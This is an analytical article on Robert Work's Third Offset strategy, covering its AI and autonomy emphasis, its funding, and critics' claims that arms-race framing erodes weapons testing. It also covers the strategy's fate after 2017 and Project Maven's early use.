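# Criticisms of Robert Work's Third Offset and AI arms-race framing

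## What Robert Work proposed for the Pentagon, 2014–2017

Robert O. Work is a retired US Marine Corps colonel and defence analyst who served as Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-ranking post in the Pentagon, from May 2014 to July 2017. He led the Third Offset, an effort to regain a military edge over China and Russia through new technology, ways of fighting and forms of organisation. He expected artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines to supply much of that edge. Later criticism of Work often depends on exactly what he proposed, which he described in more than one way.

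*A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), which the RAND Corporation prepared for a Pentagon history office, traces Work's interest in the subject to the years after he left the Marines in 2001. He then joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank that had helped the Pentagon run war games against an imagined opponent modelled on a rising China. Those games already included uncrewed vehicles with some autonomy. Work became Under Secretary of the Navy in 2009 and left in 2013 to run another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In January 2014 he and his CNAS colleague Shawn Brimley published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, which warned that rivals might adopt robotic weapons faster than the slow-moving Pentagon. After 2017 he returned to CNAS and became vice chair of the National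 Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018 and which delivered its final report in 2021.

### The two earlier offsets

An offset strategy aims to cancel an opponent's military advantage, usually in numbers, with a different kind of advantage, usually in technology. Work took the idea from Paul Kaminski, a veteran of the Pentagon's stealth aircraft programme, who had described two Cold War cases in a recorded talk.

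In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground troops as the United States and its main allies in Europe. President Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the American economy, so he relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation. That threat became less credible as the Soviet Union built up its own nuclear arsenal. From the mid-1970s the Pentagon turned to precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and the sensors needed to direct them. Soviet planners intended to attack in successive waves, accepting the loss of the leading troops to break through NATO's line. Accurate long-range weapons would let NATO destroy the later waves before they reached the front, without using nuclear weapons.

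Work treated the offset strategies of the 1950s and 1970s as proof that the approach worked. "We know it works," he told a CNAS audience in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). The RAND history is more cautious. Nobody in Eisenhower's administration spoke of a "First Offset", and only a few officials of the 1970s used the word "offset" at all. Mainly advocates of the Third Offset applied the numbered labels, decades later. More importantly, the Warsaw Pact never invaded Western Europe, so nobody knows whether either strategy would have stopped an invasion. The 1991 Gulf War did show what precision weapons could do, but against an Iraqi army much weaker than the Soviet one.

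Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official who collaborated with Work on the plan, told Gentile and colleagues that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped give people permission to think differently. That is a reasonable defence of using the story to get a large bureaucracy to change, but it gives no independent reason to expect that a third offset would succeed.

### Why Work looked to AI

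For about 25 years after the Cold War, the United States was almost alone in its ability to strike accurately with guided weapons at long range and in large numbers. Work's argument started from his belief that China and Russia were now close to matching it. In *Sustaining the Third Offset Strategy in the Next Administration*, published by War on the Rocks in 2016, Brimley and Loren DeJonge Schulman, also of CNAS, explained that the accuracy of a guided weapon hardly depends on distance, so an opponent with enough of them can threaten air bases and large ships that used to be out of reach.

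Greg Grant, formerly Work's special assistant, told Manea (2025) in *Interview with Greg Grant* that geography would put the United States at a disadvantage against China even if the two had parity in weapons. In a war over Taiwan, China could mass its forces close to home, while the United States would have to bring its own across the Pacific and operate them from a limited number of airfields and ports. U.S. forces would be outnumbered on arrival, and Grant saw no prospect of the United States ever winning on numbers, so it would have to rely on better technology.

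Work argued that the advantage lay in the battle network, the linked sensors, command systems and weapons with which a military finds, decides on and strikes targets. In an April 2016 speech in Brussels, *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he used the British air defences of 1940 as an example. Radar and human lookouts detected German bombers, and staff in underground command posts connected by telephone worked out where to concentrate the defence. Fighters, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons were then used against the bombers. China and Russia had built modern networks of this kind, and Work added in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason 2017) that both had also invested heavily in breaking American ones through cyberattack, jamming and anti-satellite weapons.

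The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, told Work that the way to beat a rival's network was to put AI and autonomous systems into the US military's own. Speed was a large part of the appeal. Ukrainian commanders had reported that Russian artillery hit them within minutes after they used a radio.

At CNAS, Work gave an example of how a learning network might operate. A US force launches seven missiles at a group of enemy ships. One flies high and watches how the ships defend themselves. If it detects something new, it reports to a learning machine, which suggests a response. The human mission commander adjusts the plan and changes the software of the next seven missiles before they launch. Work acknowledged that many people in the Pentagon doubted that anyone could perfect such a network or protect it from attack.

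Work's reasoning was weakest in moving from the need for an edge to the claim that AI would provide it, and he was fairly open about that. Members of the science board believed AI had reached a turning point but could not prove it. Work called his own list of technologies a hypothesis, to be tested through war games and demonstrations.

In the 1970s, American planners judged, correctly in Work's view, that the Soviet Union could not keep up in advanced electronics. AI, by contrast, came mostly from commercial companies, and anyone could buy or copy it. USNI News reported that Work conceded at a Washington conference in October 2016 that an advantage might last only five years. He was content to have "fast followers" as long as the United States stayed ahead, and he counted on the skill and initiative of American personnel to keep it there. A lead that the Pentagon would have to keep renewing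 is a looser idea than cancelling an opponent's strength.

### Five kinds of human-machine system

Work's speeches of 2015 and 2016 returned to the same five building blocks. The examples below come from the CNAS speech.

| Kind of system | What the machine contributes | Work's example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning machines | Sorts data or reacts faster than a person can | Israel's Iron Dome air defence, which holds fire when an incoming rocket will land on empty ground |
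| Human-machine collaboration | Helps a person to decide better and faster | The F-35 pilot's helmet, which displays information from all around the aircraft |
| Assisted human operations | Helps a person to carry out a task | Wearable electronics and combat apps for infantry |
| Human-machine combat teaming | Operates alongside a crewed system | The Apache helicopter paired with the Gray Eagle drone |
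| Network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons | Keeps working under jamming and cyberattack | A small guided bomb modified to work without GPS |

Work liked to illustrate the value of human-machine collaboration with a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat both grandmasters and machines. Chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, so the result is weak evidence for a claim about combat.

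Work's wording for the last item shifted. He introduced it at CNAS as "semi-autonomous weapons" and minutes later summed it up as "autonomous weapons", the term he had also used a month earlier, according to the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has already selected. By these definitions, the GPS-free bomb is not autonomous, since a person still chooses what it hits. Iron Dome, as Work described it, comes much closer, although he listed it under learning machines.

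Work insisted that machines would assist human decisions, not replace them. He said in Brussels that humans "will always be the ones who make decisions on lethal force, period," and ruled out a weapon that selects which person in a group to shoot. But in the same answer he made an exception for missile defence, because no person could sort sixty incoming missiles in time. The machine, he said, would do what its programmers had set it to do. Speaking to Eliason, he extended the exception to cyber and electronic warfare, again mainly for defence.

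Work expected humans to keep making the decisions about offensive action, and he did not think the United States would ever build a fully autonomous lethal robot. He did want to explore robots that use force at a human's command, and he added that people would need to "check in" on the matter in 30 years. His assurance was therefore a statement of what the Pentagon intended, and it made an exception for defensive action because of the speed required. Work also wanted the network as a whole to be faster. *Restoring the Asymmetry*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine summary of another of his 2016 speeches, gave the aim as enhancing and accelerating human control of forces. His speeches left open how far a commander can speed up and still exercise control.

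### The money, and two meanings of the Third Offset

The Pentagon first put a public price on the plan in its fiscal 2017 budget request, published in February 2016. A senior official told Defense News (2016) that the request included $3.6 billion for the plan that year and $18 billion over five years. The $3.6 billion was about 5 per cent of the $71.8 billion requested for research and development, and about 0.6 per cent of the department's total request of $582.7 billion.

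The official broke down part of the five-year figure:

- $3 billion to counter weapons that keep US forces out of a region
- $3 billion for submarine and undersea projects
- $3 billion for human-machine collaboration and teaming
- $1.7 billion for cyber and electronic warfare
- $500 million for guided munitions
- $500 million for war games and tests of new operating concepts

These items add up to $11.7 billion. Classified work probably accounts for the rest, since Inside Defense put the secret portion at more than $6 billion. On the public figures, the human-machine projects that Work called the central idea received a sixth of the money, the same share as undersea projects. In April 2017, after this request, Work approved Project Maven, the AI programme for searching drone video.

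Spending totals for the Third Offset are imprecise. The Pentagon's comptroller, Mike McCord, explained that the budget system had no tag for Third Offset programmes, so officials could count them generously or strictly. Defense News first reported the Third Offset's share as $35 million, but that figure covered only science and technology funding. Work had told his CNAS audience to expect $12–15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations, and he later spoke of roughly $25 billion over fiscal years 2016 to 2018. Brimley and Schulman, who thought the plan was off to an excellent start, pointed to larger stocks of precision munitions, extra missile tubes on submarines and a carrier-based tanker drone. Most of that is conventional hardware, and the Pentagon might have bought some of it anyway.

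The accounting was loose partly because "Third Offset" had two meanings, which Gentile and colleagues distinguish. In the narrow sense, it was an attempt to use particular technologies, above all AI and autonomous vehicles, to cancel particular Chinese and Russian advantages. In the broad sense, it was a change of outlook in which the Pentagon would treat China and Russia as strategic competitors, contrary to official thinking until well into President Obama's second term. The Pentagon would also learn to buy from commercial technology companies that had little interest in military customers, and develop new ways of fighting with what it bought.

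Work used both senses. He told the CNAS audience that technology is "never, never the final answer", although most of the speech was about technology. Grant later called the plan a competitive strategy rather than a military one, meant above all to make a distracted department concentrate on China. Analysts can reach opposite conclusions about the same years depending on whether they look for AI-enabled weapons in the field or changed priorities in strategy documents.

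Critics have raised three main objections to Work's programme and related policies. The first is that framing military AI as a race the United States must win against China and Russia hastens the arrival of unsafe weapons. The second is that the Third Offset changed little after Work left the Pentagon. The third concerns Directive 3000.09, a US policy on autonomy in weapons that predates his term as deputy secretary. Critics consider its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" too vague to restrain the weapons it covers.

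## Does talk of an AI race make military AI less safe?

Objections to the competitive premise of the Third Offset began within weeks of Work's CNAS speech. In December 2015, a critic writing on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva (probably Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of autonomous weapons) called the United States' fear of losing its technological edge a self-fulfilling prophecy. The critic reasoned that AI, unlike nuclear warheads, does not require scarce materials or closely held knowledge, and that commercial companies were already developing it. The harder the United States pursued this kind of offset, the critic argued, the more likely it was that all sides would gain the same abilities at the same time.

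The critic was responding to Work specifically and thought his assumptions belonged to the Cold War. The critic argued that offsetting China and Russia was a countermeasure and couldn't replace deciding what the United States wanted to achieve. The post also compared the $12–15 billion that Work had mentioned with Canada's annual military spending of about $16 billion. That comparison turned out to be exaggerated, because two months later the Pentagon requested $3.6 billion for the Third Offset for the year.

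The 2015 argument implies wasted money and a vanishing lead, but not unsafe weapons, since two countries could copy each other's well-tested systems. The safety objection also depends on the claim that fear of a rival changes how carefully a military tests its weapons and how much autonomy it gives them.

### Work's language about rivals

Work worried that rivals might let machines decide more. At a Washington Post event in March 2016, the NZ Herald reported, he suggested that authoritarian governments might like autonomous weapons because such weapons let a few leaders keep the power to act. He said the United States would not follow them: "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision." He made his usual exception for cyber and electronic warfare.

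In August 2016, Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, warned that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control of its weapons if its adversaries did not. According to a news report reposted in *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (Hurst, 2016), Kendall feared that Work was too optimistic in expecting people and machines together to beat robots without oversight. Army leaders quickly objected that such robots would shoot civilians. So the pressure that critics describe existed inside the Pentagon while Work was there, although he resisted it.

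Work usually spoke of a "competition". He used that word at a May 2017 conference, covered in Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017), and added that the United States would have to go "very, very carefully". Nobody had yet connected enough AI systems in one network to know how they would interact. Part of his remedy was operational test and evaluation, in which the military tests a weapon under realistic conditions before troops depend on it. He defended this slow process to an audience that often heard it called an obstacle to innovation.

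Work became more alarmed after leaving office. In November 2017 he told CNN that China's new plan to lead the world in AI was a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into the space race. He had just argued, in a report with the data firm Govini, that the US military could either lead the coming revolution or fall victim to it. In June 2018, in Defense & Aerospace Report's *CNAS’ Work on China’s Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages* (2018), he wondered whether Americans should be "more alarmist" and recommended the campaign advice to "run like you're losing". These remarks are race framing on any ordinary reading, though he also insisted that the United States was still ahead.

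### How alarm could lead to less testing

The alleged mechanism is a feedback loop in which a government that believes a rival will soon field AI weapons shortens its own tests, or lets machines take over decisions that slow its forces down. The rival can see the new weapons but not how much testing went into them, so it assumes the worst and hurries too, which confirms the first government's fears. Work gave a reason to take this step seriously in 2017, when he said that surprise would be "endemic" because the United States would not see many of its opponents' advances until it fought them.

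Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, made an early, general version of this argument in a 2018 paper. They warned that talk of an AI race could encourage developers and governments to cut corners on safety, even before any real race existed. Roff returned to the subject in a 2019 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to the editors' summary, she considered the arms-race orientation both inaccurate and potentially dangerous.

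Paul Scharre of CNAS, Work's own think tank, has made the argument most directly about weapons. In *Killer Apps* (2019), he wrote that the arms-race narrative misjudges the risks of AI and adds significant new ones. In a 2021 article for CNAS, he agreed with Roff that the label was wrong, since AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. But he thought the mere perception of a race could lead countries to skimp on testing and deploy accident-prone systems, which might escalate a conflict by mistake.

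Scharre later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and that the real contest was over which military could adopt it successfully. The small share is a good reason to doubt that the United States is in a Cold War-style arms race. It is less reassuring about safety, because a military can skip tests without spending more.

These critics have different targets. The 2015 post is about Work. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, discussed his programme in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018). She accepted that the great powers were competing but wanted to reframe the debate. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Roff in 2019 and Scharre wrote about how governments and commentators in general talk about AI. Their argument would apply to Work's "Sputnik moment" and to Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader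 in AI would rule the world.

### An illustration with two states

A simple game shows when alarm about an AI race could matter. Two states each choose whether to test a new AI weapon fully or field it early, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and the other state's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
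| State tests fully | 4 | 0 |
| State fields early | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the first state thinks the rival will test with probability *p*. Testing has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and fielding early has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Testing is better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3.

Suppose the state at first believes there is a 0.8 probability that the rival will test. Testing is then worth 3.2 and fielding early is worth 2.8, so the state tests. Alarming speeches then lower its estimate to 0.6. Testing is now worth 2.4 and fielding early is worth 2.6, so the state fields early, although nothing about the weapon or the rival has changed. If the rival reasons in the same way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had tested.

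The result depends on the payoff of 3 for fielding early alone. If that payoff is 5 instead, fielding early is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every probability *p*. Both states then field early whatever they believe about each other, so race framing makes no difference. To avoid this outcome, they would need to change the payoffs, for example through an agreement with inspections and penalties.

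Which version is closer to reality depends on how much a country gains by being first with an AI weapon that it has not fully tested. In 2018 Work said China hoped to repeat the American experience with guided weapons, where the first mover had a huge advantage for 20 years. That suggests the gain is large, but he had earlier estimated that an American lead in AI would last perhaps five years. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish competitor, though her essay is about AI in general. A country also gains little by being first with an unreliable weapon. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that autonomous drones from US start-ups often failed in Ukraine and that fairly basic jamming could defeat them.

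Alarm could also lead a government to overestimate the payoff from winning. If it hears often enough that the winner in AI will dominate the world, it may believe the payoff is 5 when it is actually 3. Race framing would then do harm even if nobody's estimate of the rival's caution had changed.

### Work's replies

Work did not answer these critics by name in his interviews, but he clearly thought that the competition was real whatever it was called, and that China had begun it without being prompted by American rhetoric. In June 2018 he said he might have been wrong to speak of a third American offset, because the phrase implied that the United States had time to prepare one. He argued that China was already offsetting American strengths.

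He described that effort to Defense & Aerospace Report. He said industrial espionage had shortened the time China needed to develop new weapons. Its doctrine aimed to break the US battle network, and Work thought China would count this as victory even if it destroyed few ships or aircraft. Chinese forces meant to strike first with large salvos of ballistic missiles, which cost less than a first-rate air force and could outrange American weapons. Beijing then hoped to use AI to surpass the United States, and it kept secret weapons in reserve for a war. To explain why even parity in guided weapons was alarming, he recalled the battle of Okinawa in 1945, where by his figures only 14 per cent of 2,800 kamikaze aircraft got through but they sank 34 ships.

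This reply to the self-fulfilling prophecy criticism is persuasive for most of the programme. Espionage, missiles and attacks on networks do not depend on AI, and Work had given several of them as reasons for starting the Third Offset. The AI part is harder to judge. China published its national AI plan in July 2017, more than two years after the Pentagon announced the Third Offset. The interviewer, Vago Muradian, joked to Work that the plan was therefore "all your fault", and Work laughed. The timing is consistent with the prophecy, but equally consistent with the Chinese government responding to progress in commercial AI.

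The safety objection still applies even if Work was right about China. Competition, real or imagined, can tempt a military to cut its tests, and Scharre accepts that military competition in AI brings real risks.

Work came closest to answering the safety criticism in August 2019, in a talk better known for his attack on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* reported that he thought the United States needed to work with Russia and China to ensure none of them built a "destabilizing" AI system. His main fear was an AI in a nuclear command system that would launch when certain conditions were met. He also imagined a Chinese command centre where a computer concluded that the Americans were about to attack and recommended striking first. People would still decide in that second case, but on advice they could not easily check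 in time.

A 2026 essay, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, supports his second fear more than his first. It says no government is likely to hand nuclear launch to a machine, but lists arms racing among the ways AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war. Work and the critics of race framing held similar views on this subject. He wanted to restrain the most dangerous systems while still warning about the rest. The critics would say that such warnings make restraint harder to negotiate, and in Breaking Defense's report of the talk, Work did not explain how the three governments would verify one another's promises.

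The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Work advises and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chairs, has since gone further than Work did in office. In September 2025 it published an updated plan for a new offset, *Offset-X Evolved*, in which Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) declare that competition has given way to an "Era of Confrontation" and urge the United States to move as if it were already under attack. They imagine a war over Taiwan in 2027 that the United States loses, partly because its allies still rely on "slow, human-in-the-loop targeting processes". In a preface, Schmidt and the group's president call for a "largely automated warfighting system" that would act faster than any opponent who depends on people.

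Here Lyons and colleagues recommend the step towards delegation that critics of race framing fear. It would be unfair to attribute the wording to Work, because he is one of four members of the board of advisors and the group's staff wrote the plan. The staff state that it does not represent a consensus of the experts they consulted. Lyons and colleagues argue partly from fear of China, but they also rely heavily on the war in Ukraine, where they say both armies use millions of drones a year and soldiers can come under fire within minutes of being detected.

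### Evidence from the Pentagon in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He considered moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting and hiring rules. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

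This is the clearest support for the critics so far. A defence secretary openly argued that the AI race justified accepting more risk and reducing the obstacles posed by testing. The argument is evidence of intent, but it does not establish that anyone has fielded an unsafe weapon as a result. The Pentagon's capacity to catch such a weapon is also limited. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible military AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

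Race framing was probably not the only reason for the hurry. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy had also stressed rapid adoption of commercial AI. Toh and Ayoub emphasise technology companies' growing influence over how the Pentagon buys and tests their products. The two explanations overlap because those companies also use race framing. Toh and Ayoub cite the chief technology officer of Palantir, a large military AI contractor, who has blamed regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China.

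The connection to Work is weak. Hegseth did not mention him or the Third Offset, and credited the American lead in military AI to President Trump's first term. Work may have helped to make alarm about Chinese AI respectable in Washington, but it would be hard to measure how much. The two men also disagree about testing, which Hegseth listed as a blocker and Work had defended in 2017 as part of the answer to unpredictable machines.

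The largest reported cuts to testing came before the AI strategy. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent check on whether new weapons work. Figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), imply that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month. The number recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 a year later. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise for some of it.

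Fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps in buying a weapon, receive especially little attention. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 of them in February 2026. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that by August the office had also removed all its public reports from its website. Their removal makes it harder for outsiders to judge the effects.

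Hegseth's order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), mentions neither AI nor China. He cited redundant functions, savings of more than $300 million a year and a wish to deploy weapons faster. Anonymous sources in Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) said instead that the office had long irritated the military services and had then provoked senior leaders by deciding to oversee Golden Dome, Trump's $175 billion missile defence project. Bertrand reported the same sequence for CNN in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*. On this evidence, the dispute over Golden Dome explains the timing of the cuts better than race framing does. The cuts still matter to the safety objection, because they left fewer people to test weapons just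 before Hegseth demanded that AI reach the troops more quickly.

The cuts to civilian protection have a similar history. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian deaths, partly by mapping where civilians were before an attack, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, connects the decision to Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality", a view about how to fight that does not depend on a race with China. AI did play a part afterwards, when the department cut key staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to Turse (2026) in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported that senior officers had advised Hegseth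 to keep the programme. They reported in August 2026 that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the reaction might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme.

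## Did the Third Offset last after 2017?

Work left the Pentagon in July 2017, and within months commentators were asking whether the Third Offset had ended with his departure. The name fell out of official use by the end of the year. Many of the ideas survived, although it is hard to say how much of that was Work's doing. There is little public evidence that the United States has regained the edge over China that Work wanted.

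### How the effort wound down

Work had run the Third Offset through two bodies he set up in the autumn of 2014. The Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel picked promising ideas to present to him, and he decided which deserved more money. The other, the Breakfast Club, searched the Pentagon for such ideas and tried to win colleagues over. Grant, who directed the panel, told Manea that the Breakfast Club met every other week in the conference room next to Work's office, so everyone could see it had his support.

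The arrangement depended on a deputy secretary who cared about it. Work's successor, former Boeing executive Patrick Shanahan, was more interested in making operations routine than in disrupting them. Kathryn Harris, who had worked on the Third Offset, told Gentile and colleagues that Shanahan chaired the panel only once. Grant recalled that the panel last met in June or July 2018. The Breakfast Club also closed.

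James Mattis, who became defence secretary in January 2017, apparently did not object to the ideas behind the Third Offset. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in October 2017 that Mattis saw it as a method for finding new capabilities and not as a strategy. But Mattis did not use the name. An officer who worked on modernisation told Foreign Policy (2017) that after a wedding "you don't hang a picture of your old girlfriend on the wall." Two defence officials said that priorities had changed. Mattis was concentrating on Islamic State and spent less time on modernisation than his predecessor, Ash Carter.

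Work was particularly worried that a reorganisation would put two offices at the bottom of a new hierarchy: the Strategic Capabilities Office, which found new uses for existing weapons, and the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, which dealt with technology companies. He told Foreign Policy that he thought they had "staying power", and he was right. The innovation unit dropped "Experimental" from its name in 2018, and in 2019 Congress stopped an attempt to move the capabilities office further down the bureaucracy. However, Carter had created both offices, and the two bodies that Work set up himself did not last through his successor's tenure.

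The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, concluded that the Pentagon under Mattis largely continued the same strategies and dropped only the label.

### What the critics thought was missing

Outsiders found it hard to tell whether the Pentagon had abandoned the Third Offset, because it had never written the plan down and had published no list of goals. Stephen Welby, the assistant secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2016 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that there was no Third Offset strategy document in his desk or in Work's safe (C4ISRNET, 2016). He added that the department had ways of measuring progress but would not discuss them in public.

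Analysts were divided by the end of 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017). Some doubted that any technology could make up for the Pentagon's outdated weapons-buying system. Others thought the department was pursuing technology for its own sake, without deciding which problems mattered most. A few called the plan an excuse for more defence spending. That charge looks weak, since Carter's 2017 request for research and development exceeded the previous year's by less than 1 per cent after inflation.

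Soon after Work's CNAS speech, the defence analyst Robert Haddick raised a more serious criticism, about economics, in War on the Rocks' *Is the U.S. Military's Plan to Keep its Edge Fatally Flawed?* He pointed out that both earlier offsets had saved money. Nuclear weapons had cost less than a larger army, and a single precision weapon could do the job of a hundred or a thousand unguided ones. Haddick could not find a comparable saving in Work's five kinds of human-machine system. Work had not said whether they would make American missiles many times more likely to hit, or much cheaper than Chinese ones.

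Hasik (2018), who taught at the National Defense University, made a similar argument in *Beyond the Third Offset* after Work left office. He wrote that a good strategy needs "an economical theory of victory", meaning an affordable way to defeat or deter the enemy, and doubted that the Third Offset had one. AI might speed up decisions during a missile attack, but the Army and Navy would still have a limited number of interceptors, many of which cost more than the missiles they were meant to stop. Hasik also doubted that the United States had a lasting advantage over China in AI. He warned that if autonomous precision weapons became widely available, China might benefit rather than the United States, because American forces depend on large ports, airbases and aircraft carriers that make good targets.

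Hasik's alternative was to blockade China's maritime trade from a distance. American ships could stay farther from Chinese missiles, and the Navy would need no new technology. The plan at least has a clear theory of how to win, but a blockade works slowly, and Work's team was trying to prevent China from seizing Taiwan before the United States could respond.

### RAND's three tests

Gentile and colleagues made the fullest attempt to judge the outcome in their 2021 history for RAND. They proposed three tests:

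- Did the Third Offset cancel Chinese and Russian military advantages? They thought it was too early to say.
- Did the Pentagon adopt its main ideas in the 2018 National Defense Strategy? They answered yes.
- Did it help the Pentagon to work with Silicon Valley? They answered yes again.

They were harsher about the military result in their conclusion, accepting that the Third Offset, during its short life, had produced no set of capabilities that offset China's and Russia's. Their favourable judgement therefore depends on using the term in its broad sense, to mean a change in how the Pentagon thought and did business.

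The 2018 strategy strongly resembles Work's ideas. Mattis's staff wrote that "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism" was now the main concern of US national security. They called China a strategic competitor, listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies, and recognised that private companies produced much of the innovation.

The resemblance does not show that Work caused the change. Gentile and colleagues concede that they cannot show a direct link and that the shift "might have occurred even in the absence of the Third Offset." Several other senior officials already had similar ideas in 2014, and the incoming Trump administration was arguably readier than Obama's to treat China as a rival. The evidence also comes largely from interviews with participants, because most of the documents were on hard drives and servers that the historians could not easily search.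 Gentile and colleagues handled these accounts carefully and warned that their history was not an audit, but people who spent three years promoting an idea are likely to see it in the next strategy document.

The historians also argue that the Third Offset ended largely because it had succeeded. Once its ideas were official policy, the Pentagon had less need for a panel designed to get round the bureaucracy. But Selva worried that officials had written the ideas into the strategy without building them into the wider institution. If he was right, the panel closed too early, because the next defence secretary would write another strategy and might discard the ideas, or people might forget them.

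### The defenders' case

Work told Gentile and colleagues that he considered the 2018 National Defense Strategy (NDS) essentially the Third Offset. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon strategy official under Mattis, largely agreed. He said the 2018 document was broader and less focused on technology, but that the department "could not have had the NDS without the Third Offset", which had supplied much of the analysis. Colby's opinion deserves more weight than Work's because he was crediting an earlier administration. In his interview with Manea, Grant said that much of the strategy came out of conversations between Work and Mattis during the months they served together. That describes a more specific influence than similar wording would suggest, although Grant is again a sympathetic source.

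Grant's main reply to the critics was that they had misunderstood the plan. "It was a competitive strategy, not a military strategy," he said. In his account, Work used the name "Third Offset" to get senior officials into a room to discuss the competition, and was not trying to write a plan for defeating China in a war. This is a fair answer to the complaint about the missing document.

It is less convincing as an answer to Haddick and Hasik. In *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea, 2025), Bajraktari, another of Work's former aides, explained that a competitive strategy also has to make economic sense, describing it as a long-term effort to make investments that impose costs on the opponent. Grant himself thought parity with China would not be enough, so getting the Pentagon's attention was only a start.

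Bajraktari insisted that the Third Offset did have a theory of victory, which he called deterrence by denial. The United States would convince an opponent that American forces could find and destroy an invasion force before it achieved its aims. This theory does not explain why the United States could afford the plan. Grant came closer to an economic argument, recalling that Work considered hypersonic missiles too expensive to buy in large numbers and wanted cheap autonomous weapons instead. Grant also admitted that it had been harder to interest the Pentagon in this part of the plan.

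Both men credit Work with starting changes in how the armed services intend to fight. Grant's best example, which doesn't involve AI, is the use of land-based missiles against ships. In 2014 or 2015, Work's office wanted the Army to consider the idea, so it slipped a line into a speech by Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel recalling that the Army had run coastal artillery in the 1800s. According to Grant, this gave cover to officers who already liked the idea, and land forces have since taken up the role. Bajraktari sees Work's influence in later plans to disperse ships, aircraft and troops, and in Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. He went on to found the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that Work advises, so he has a stake in this account. Even he thinks the next offset should mainly put the third one into practice on a large scale.

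### Project Maven

Project Maven is the strongest evidence that something practical from the Third Offset lasted, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of who influenced whom. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes how it began. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, had the idea of using AI to search drone video, and Work asked for a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Work was impressed and approved the project in April 2017.

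He wanted the software in real use by the end of that year. Cukor's team met the deadline by sending it to special operations troops in Somalia, who found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped the operators get some value from it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human analysts had missed. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong. By the end of 2018 more than 60 sites had used Maven, but many of the intended users remained reluctant.

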